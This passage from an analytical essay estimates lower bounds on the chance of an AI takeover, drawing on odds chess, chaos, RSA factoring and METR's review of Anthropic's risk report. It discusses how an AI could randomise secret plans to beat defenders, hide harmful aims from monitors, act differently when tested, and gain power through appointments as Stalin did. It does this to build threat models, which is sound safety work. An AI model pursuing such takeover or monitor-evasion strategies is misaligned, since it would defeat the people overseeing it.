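This is a problem for anyone who publishes a reference plan to convince sceptics, because defenders can read it too. The bound should then use the 5%, unless there is reason to think the defenders would miss the warning, as the Incas did when Pizarro copied Cortés.

An AI can do better if it has several plans and keeps its choice secret. Suppose it has two plans like the one above, and the defenders can prepare for only one.

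| What the AI does | Defenders prepare for plan A | Defenders prepare for plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts A | 5% | 60% |
| Attempts B | 60% | 5% |
| Picks one at random, in secret | 32.5% | 32.5% |

With ten such plans, picking one at random would guarantee a 54.5% chance of success, but only if each plan needs its own defence. If a single measure, such as cutting the power to the AI's computers, worked against all ten, the guarantee would fall back to 5%.

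A superintelligence might also have a plan that nobody has foreseen, so defenders could not prepare for it specifically. But a plan that no human has thought of can't be a reference plan, so anyone who relies on an unforeseen plan has to argue separately that it exists.

### Hoel's no-win scenario

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel doubts that it does. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he grants for the sake of argument that someone builds an AI 100 times smarter than people at every kind of problem they solve. He thinks people who fear it imagine something like Doctor Who, the television hero who can always think of a way out because the scriptwriters make sure there is one. Hoel argues that many real-world problems have no vastly better solution for a smarter mind to find. He compares conquering the world to the Kobayashi Maru,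 a training exercise in *Star Trek* that cadets can't win however well they play.

Hoel also argues that a small handicap can cancel a huge advantage in skill. His example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. He expects that great human players would consistently beat a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late, because even if it thought 100 times faster, its factories would not work any faster. He likens an AI facing humanity to a player who starts with a single drone on a map covered with the enemy's bases.

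Hoel concludes that no strategy can *consistently* conquer the world, and a reader objected that the argument depends heavily on that word. An AI with a 5% chance of takeover would not win consistently, but that chance is still alarming. Hoel also assumes a lone AI that has to win a war, while another reader thought people were more likely to hand over control voluntarily. Both objections are good, but neither affects his claim about handicaps, which chess players have been able to test.

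### Chess with missing pieces

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses ratings to predict how well AlphaZero, rated about 3,500, would play without its queen. It values a pawn at about 200 rating points and concludes that the missing queen would lower AlphaZero's rating to about 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should then beat AlphaZero reliably.

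An early experiment seemed to support this. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes ten games its author played against Stockfish, with Stockfish missing its queen. The author lost only one, mostly because they avoided blunders and traded pieces. A commenter later pointed out that the result holds only for ordinary engines, which choose their moves assuming the opponent will reply as well as possible. An engine without its queen loses to perfect replies whatever it does, so its calculations give little preference to the moves a person would find hardest to answer.

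Volunteers working with the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have built versions that do look for such moves. In 2024, one version played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. It won 14, drew two and lost two, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook, and drew a match in which it gave up its queen, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura's games were blitz and bullet, in which each player has a few minutes or less.

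In a public challenge in March 2026, Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win more than they lost over 30 consecutive games. Players had about three minutes each in the first 300 games, and Leela scored over 86%, so the organisers added an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, finished ahead, 20 to 14, after a losing record on his first day.

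People do much better when they have time to think. In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played Leela with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela replied at blitz speed. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five against players with an average rating of 2,166. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. But its performance was about 600 rating points lower than in blitz games with the same handicap.

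Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates which players would have an even chance against the engine in slow games. Without a knight, Leela would be an even match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600. Without a rook, it would match an international master (the title below grandmaster) rated about 2,400. Without both knights, it would match a player rated about 2,000, though this estimate is based on very few games. In blitz, a person needs to be close to international master level to break even when Leela has no queen, so the prediction of 1,500 was far too low for fast games.

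In chess, a large enough advantage in skill can overcome a small handicap, but not a large one, such as starting with only a king and pawns. A person who plays perfectly should always beat an engine that starts without a rook, so the best result Leela could guarantee was a loss. It still won 18 of 31 games because people make mistakes. A low guaranteed bound is therefore weak reassurance if the defenders are unlikely to find the best response.

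There are several reasons not to apply these figures to a takeover. Leela's odds versions have played more than a million games, but an AI can't rehearse taking over the world. Chess players can see the whole board, whereas an AI could hide what it is doing. Chess pieces can't change sides, as Cortés's allies did. And nobody knows how to convert an army or a power grid into pawns, so we can't say whether an AI in a data centre would be missing the equivalent of a knight or nearly all its pieces. The effect of time seems more likely to apply, since an AI would do better in a crisis that gave people minutes to respond than in one that lasted months.

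### Prediction, control and luck

Some limits apply to any mind, however much time it has. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates one for a simplified pinball machine in which a ball bounces between three round discs. If each disc has radius *R* and the discs are at least *L* apart, every bounce multiplies a small error in the ball's position by at least 2*L*/*R*. After *N* bounces:

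error ≥ (2*L*/*R*)^*N* × initial error

With *R* at 2 centimetres and *L* at 5, the error grows fivefold at each bounce. An initial error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is enough for the ball to miss a disc it would otherwise have hit in the centre. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow a much smaller initial error, so no intelligence could predict the ball's path any further. Before that limit, predicting each additional bounce requires measurements five times as precise.

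Systems that amplify small errors like this are called chaotic. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of weather, which a detailed simulation predicts less well than historical averages do after about ten days. They also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses these limits to dismiss stories in which an AI's remark slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice and sets off a long chain of events that ends in the AI's victory. It also casts doubt on whether an AI could manipulate a person by simulating their brain, because the simulation might stop matching the real brain within a second.

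AI Impacts acknowledges that few people's worries depend on the story about the tone of voice. The argument about simulation also does not rule out simpler methods of persuasion. The AI that beat champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues did not need to know exactly how each listener would react.

Someone who can act quickly or forcefully enough can control a system even if they predict it poorly. Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so it spends little time in the chaotic part of the machine. A commenter on the forum copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that this refutes the claim that chaos limits a player's skill. Similarly, the hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast control systems can keep it in place by correcting small deviations before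 they grow.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that a similar argument would show that humans can't make plans. They obviously can, by finding the predictable parts of the world. To show that chaos would stop a superintelligence, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all of those parts, which is hard to believe while science is still making progress.

These replies are convincing about chaos, but controlling a chaotic system requires some means of acting on it. The reactor's systems work because engineers surrounded the gas with magnets. An AI that wanted to steer a society would need ways to influence it often and quickly, and each intervention would give someone a chance to notice. People would also resist, unlike a pinball. So an AI that can't predict far ahead needs more resources and access than one that can, and it may not have them at the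 start.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reaches a similar view of planning from research on human experts. He agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility, but human experts don't work that way either. A chess master can't calculate a win from the first move, but recognises situations as they arise and responds better than a novice does. Similarly, Sotala expects an AI to adapt faster than its human opponents.

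Sotala also gives evidence that most people are not close to the limits of prediction. In a forecasting tournament, the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. But expertise develops only where people get clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get plenty of it and become very good, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers often don't. Sotala suggests that an AI could learn a great deal about people from records of their behaviour online. Those records contain few attempts to seize power and no attempt by an AI to take over the world, so they might not give an AI enough feedback to become good at judging how a takeover would go.

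Luck affects even players with excellent judgement. Sotala cites poker and warfare as activities in which the best moves reliably improve a player's chances without guaranteeing success. Even AlphaZero lost 24 of the 1,200 chess games it played against Stockfish. The lower-bound inequality already allows for luck, because both sides are probabilities. If humans would need luck for a plan to work, an AI that matched them would need no more luck than they did.

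Luck matters more when one side has to win every time, as defenders must if many AIs might try to take over. If 20 AIs made independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 64%.

### Whether other AIs would hold it back

Those other AIs might instead protect people. Since a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson has argued that AI progress will probably come from many teams that learn from one another, so no single project is likely to get far enough ahead to take over. Respondents to Mowshowitz's poll were most doubtful about the step in which the AI stops its rivals.

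Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that we should compare an AI with people who have the best AI tools of the day, not with people working alone. A new AI that makes pictures much faster than an artist could in 2015 may be only slightly faster than an artist who uses AI. In a contest, improvements on both sides can cancel out. Grace imagines that if brilliant AI prosecutors faced equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, the courts would convict about as many people as before.

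She also points out that a whole society can do far more than one mind. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people and several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the help of the famously intelligent mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat cleverer than him would not have finished it in an afternoon. This argument is strong against a single AI that is only slightly better than people, but much weaker against the hundreds of millions of copies that Karnofsky describes, which could divide a society's work between them.

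The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further, arguing that humans with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over the long term, where detailed prediction fails and intelligence matters less. According to AI Impacts, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks their conclusion is probably wrong. A chief executive may need charm as well as intelligence, so the data don't show that more intelligence would be useless. The data suggest that a superintelligence's advantage over people would be smaller than one might expect, but not that it would have almost none.

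How well rivals could restrain an AI depends on which side they take. Suppose there are ten AIs, and the strongest is 10% more powerful than each of the others. It has about 11% of the total power, so the other nine would easily defeat it if they united, even if a conqueror can win with less than half of the total. But if five of the nine joined the strongest AI, their alliance would have 60% of the power.

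Karnofsky's scenario, in which all the AIs cooperate against people, is the extreme case. Rivals with different goals might have reason to oppose a takeover that would leave them powerless. But they might instead prefer dividing the world with the leading AI to protecting humans who can switch them off. Having many AIs therefore gives some protection against one that acts alone, but little against a fault they all share.

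People would also have to trust the AIs that defend them. Grace argues that companies may avoid using AIs whose loyalty they can't check, which would make it harder for a hostile AI to gain influence. But the same caution would make governments slow to give a loyal AI control over their defences, while a hostile AI could attack without waiting for permission.

In computer security, defenders can be slower than attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that found an AI model could work out how to exploit a software flaw after the company had published a repair but before users received it. In such a case the defenders already have a solution, but most people's computers are still vulnerable. Better AI could help write the repair sooner, but the company would still have to deliver it to every user.

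### How far behind the rivals are

The model in that report was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, rather than one of the leading models that companies keep on their own computers. The gap between open-weight models and the leading ones is a rough measure of how strong an AI's rivals would be.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, similarly finds that the leading open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026.

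These gaps are short compared with most successful takeovers by humans. Cortés needed more than two years to conquer Mexico. If an AI needed that long, many other groups would probably have models at least as capable as it was at the start, though it might have improved too.

But AI can improve a great deal in a few months, as it did on the Remote Labor Index. If AI research speeds up, rivals that stay three months behind will fall further behind in ability. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, a company's most capable AI, which may be the one most able to attempt a takeover, could be further ahead of its rivals than comparisons of public models suggest.

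The scores also don't measure how much computing power each side has. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model nearly as good as the leading ones, but not the data centres to run millions of copies. If a contest depended on the number of copies running, a company with huge data centres that was three months behind would be a much more serious rival than thousands of people with the same model and a few computers each.

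## Using the bound in a threat model

Governments and AI developers must choose their defences without knowing how a contest between AIs would go. Security engineers begin such choices with a threat model, a structured account of who or what could cause harm, how, and what would stop it. The lower bound provides a test for safeguards. A safeguard is inadequate if people can devise a plan that defeats it and an AI could carry out that plan as well as people could.

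A safeguard that passes the test withstands every plan people have thought of, but it may still fail against one they haven't. In the same way, someone who can't break into their own house has learned that the lock would stop them, but not that it would stop a locksmith. To show that the safeguard is adequate, a developer needs an upper limit on what the AI could do, which the lower-bound argument doesn't provide.

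### How cryptographers allow for unknown attacks

Cryptographers also work from a lower bound, since an attacker can do at least as much as the best known attack on a code allows. They therefore choose keys long enough to leave a margin for attacks that nobody has found yet.

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on two large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product. The company RSA published a set of such products as challenges, and each solution is an existence proof that anyone can check. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives an 896-bit product and its two prime factors, so a sceptic only has to multiply them.

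The previous factoring record, an 829-bit number, was set in February 2020, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026). On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used machines that would otherwise have been idle.

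We can estimate how much the bound rose from the running time of the best general factoring method. For a number *n*, the work grows roughly as:

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *n*)^(2/3))

| Size of number | Status | Work compared with the 2020 record |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | Record from February 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | Record on 3 September 2026 | 2.6 |
| 896 bits | Record on 19 September 2026 | 6.7 |
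| 1,024 bits | Size the web has phased out | 200 |
| 2,048 bits | Usual minimum today | 230 billion |

The formula ignores practical matters such as memory, so the larger figures are rough. *Is RSA broken?*, a site that monitors attacks, also estimates that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the current record.

The web phased out 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago, although McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, knows of nobody who has factored one. That caution now looks wise, because Weis said after his record that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could break such keys. Some government may already have done so secretly, so the public record is only a lower bound on what attackers can do. A 512-bit key that shipped with the Netscape browser in March 1999 had no safety margin, because somebody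 factored another number of that size later that year. McPherrin has now factored the Netscape key on his own computer.

Better engineering produced the September records, but new ideas can raise the bound too. In the same month, researchers published a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring, which according to Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) lowers the computing power needed by orders of magnitude. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, had since reduced the resources needed to forge 1,024-bit signatures and to factor keys of that size. Anyone who had watched only the factoring records would have underestimated the attackers. Keys of 2,048 bits are still secure because their safety margin was large enough to withstand these advances.

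A defender against AI can't add a safety margin as easily as a cryptographer can. Doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the known attack take about a billion times as much computation, but nobody knows how to make a takeover a billion times as hard. The nearest substitute is to give human testers advantages that the AI wouldn't have, such as inside information and extra time, and require that the safeguard still holds. This would provide some margin, though the developer wouldn't know how much.

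### Thresholds that compare AI with experts

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities they would treat as dangerous, often by comparison with skilled people. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the threshold for automated AI research is double the rate of progress that people achieved without AI. The report also considers how close the company's models are to replacing its technical staff, including the staff's judgement about which research is worth doing.

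Google DeepMind and OpenAI made similar comparisons in the 2025 versions of their frameworks. One of DeepMind's thresholds was an AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. One of OpenAI's was a model that helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

These thresholds resemble the matching premise, but each covers one kind of work, so a model with uneven abilities could cross one without being able to carry out any takeover plan as well as people could. A model could also stay below every published threshold and still match people at everything some simple plan requires. A developer therefore has to check models against plans as well as thresholds.

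It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of its report and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Nothing changes suddenly between 1.97 and 2, so this uncertainty matters less than it might seem, provided that Anthropic treats the threshold as the early warning it is meant to be.

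### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

When a model completes a task in a test, we know it can do the task, unless it cheated or had seen the answer. When it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it unclear instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Two changes to the settings nearly tripled one model's score on a set of puzzle games. Users may also find better ways to prompt a model long after its developer has finished testing it. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and a developer who wants to prove that the model can't do something needs different evidence.

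METR (2026) tried to get such evidence before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. If a model solves nearly everything, a much more capable model could get about the same score.

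METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poorly what to measure in an open-ended research task. METR also considered the trend in earlier models and some information from Anthropic. Its judgement is sensible, but it concerns the model as a whole, and an outsider can't check it as easily as a score.

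The difficulty has grown since June. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that by August, Anthropic's models had also reached the top of the company's best task-based research tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's report adds that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the result is a poor guide to what it would do in actual use.

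### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One part of Anthropic's report examines a narrower danger than takeover. A model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The report rates this risk as low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. The previous report rated it as very low.

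In October, METR published an assessment of this part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to how it had trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

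The review was fairly light. The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report but had no wider access to the company, which could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request. METR had also based its reasoning partly on limited ability a year earlier, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

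A developer can argue that its AI couldn't do serious damage, that it wouldn't try, or that safeguards would stop it. Once the matching premise holds for a workable plan, the developer can no longer make the first argument. The danger in Anthropic's report needs a much less ambitious reference plan than a takeover does, because people have already corrupted research from the inside. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for dozens of papers over several years before junior colleagues reported him in 2011.

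Greater ability would also weaken the argument that the AI wouldn't try. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight of them. Several of its other claims depend on this one. The company treats the fact that it has seen no severe misalignment as evidence that there is none, because it thinks a model would probably fail to hide it. A more capable AI might succeed, as Stapel did in hiding his misconduct from his employers.

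Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance a model has harmful aims it would act on. If monitoring would reveal such aims 90% of the time, and it reveals nothing, the chance falls to 1.1%. If the model can hide its aims as well as a dishonest employee, so that monitoring would reveal them 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 8.2%.

| | Model can't match people | Model matches people |
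|---|---|---|
| Chance of harmful aims, after monitoring finds none | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Chance it could do the damage if nothing stopped it | 1% | 30% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 30% | 30% |
| Overall risk | 0.003% | 0.7% |

The risk rises more than 200-fold even though the safeguards are as good as before. To bring the risk back down, the safeguards would have to fail about once in 740 attempts instead of three times in ten. The public record gives some reason to doubt that they are that reliable. Anthropic disclosed in August that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse. Its report also describes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz highlights in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

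METR's conclusion about the July models may still be right, since an AI is safe as long as it can't do much harm. But this reason for calling the risk low will stop applying as models improve, and the problems with testing make it hard to know when.

### How people misuse the bound

People often treat a reference plan as a forecast because it usually takes the form of a story. They defend its details, or give a date for its ending, when they only need to show that the plan would work. Critics make the same mistake when they argue that events are unlikely to follow the story. To check whether the details are only an illustration, one can ask whether the argument would still hold if the AI did something else.

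Treating the lower bound as an upper bound is like choosing a 900-bit key because the factoring record is 896 bits. This mistake is easy to recognise in a safety document, because the only evidence given that an AI can't do something is that people tried and failed.

A threat model can also lead defenders to prepare for only one scenario. If a government read the Sable story and spent its whole budget on preventing pandemics, it would be better protected against disease, but an AI that didn't need a pandemic would face no new obstacle. If every safeguard blocks a step in the same story, the defenders haven't considered what the AI would do instead. It is better to block something that many plans have in common, as the arithmetic of alternative plans showed.

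Critics make a related mistake when they rebut one plan and conclude that they have rebutted them all. titotal gave good reasons to doubt that an AI could soon build nanomachines, but those reasons don't apply to an AI that a government has put in charge of its drones. A critic who thinks an obstacle would stop every plan should explain why no plan could avoid it.

### When no evidence could count against the claim

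Whenever a critic finds a hole in a plan, people who believe the threat is real can reply that a superintelligence would think of a better one. If they would give this reply whatever the critic found, no evidence could count against their belief, and there was no point in offering a plan.

Appealing to unknown takeover plans isn't foolish. Cryptographers also worry about attacks that nobody has thought of, but they can justify the size of their safety margins, for example by how quickly known attacks have improved. They can also be wrong in a way that everyone would notice. Anyone making the appeal should similarly say how likely an unknown takeover plan is and what would lower that estimate.

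A technique that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War gives a rough estimate of what testers haven't found. Suppose testers defeat a safeguard 40 times, and six of their methods appear only once. The chance that the next success will use a new method is then about 6 in 40, or 15%. If further testing brought the total to 200 successes, with only two methods appearing once, the estimate would fall to 1%. This estimate applies only to attackers who search as the testers do, and a superintelligence might search quite differently. Still, someone who accepts both the bound and the estimate should worry less about unknown human attacks as the estimate falls, and could then explain why an AI would find others.

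Another way to make the claim testable is to state what any successful plan would need, even a plan nobody can describe. For example, every plan for a lasting takeover needs a supply of electricity and some way to survive people's attempts to reverse it. Defenders can investigate how an AI might fail to get these things even if they don't know its plan.

Reassurances about AI can be just as hard to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies don't make structured claims about safety that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control, and a good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. She also thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead. A developer who answers every worrying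 incident by saying that the next model will behave better is also making a claim that no incident could disprove.

### A worked threat model

Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922. He used his influence over appointments to promote people loyal to him, and by the end of the decade he had defeated his rivals. A government that lets an AI recommend people for senior posts could use his rise as a reference plan. All the probabilities below are invented.

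| Part of the threat model | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference plan | Gain influence over appointments, fill important posts with allies, and defeat attempts at removal |
| Skills required | Judging people, writing persuasive advice, keeping leaders' trust for years, keeping allies loyal |
| Weakest premise | Matching, because there is little evidence on whether AI can keep people's trust and loyalty for years |
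| Resulting bound | 0.0025 for control of one country, and no useful bound for the world |
| What would change it | How much authority the government gives the AI, who else checks appointments, and better evidence on trust |

Suppose an ambitious official has a 0.1 chance of gaining enough influence over appointments, then a 0.2 chance of filling the important posts, and a 0.25 chance of then defeating everyone who tries to remove them. Their chance of success is 0.005. If we are 50% confident that the AI could match such an official throughout, its chance of success is at least half that, or 0.0025. We can add nothing for the case where it falls short, because its chance might then be zero.

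Stalin never ruled the world, so a world takeover would need at least one more step, which no human has completed. If reasonable estimates of that step's chance of success go down to zero, so does the lower bound on the chance of a world takeover. The plan is therefore a reason to worry about losing control of a government, but a nonzero bound for the world requires another plan or a better argument about the last step.

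The bound would rise from 0.0025 to 0.025 if the government gave the AI the influence that the official had to win. Good evidence that AI can keep people's trust for years would raise the bound less. If that evidence increased our confidence in the matching premise from 50% to 90%, the original bound would rise only to 0.0045.

The government could also require officials who don't rely on the AI to approve each appointment. If this cut the chance of filling the important posts from 0.2 to 0.02, the bound would fall to 0.00025. With both changes, the AI would have its influence from the start but much less chance of using it, and the bound would be 0.0025 again. The government would first have to test whether people could get around the rule, since a clever official might do so easily. Even if the rule passed this test, it wouldn't protect against an AI that the government had put in command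 of its army.
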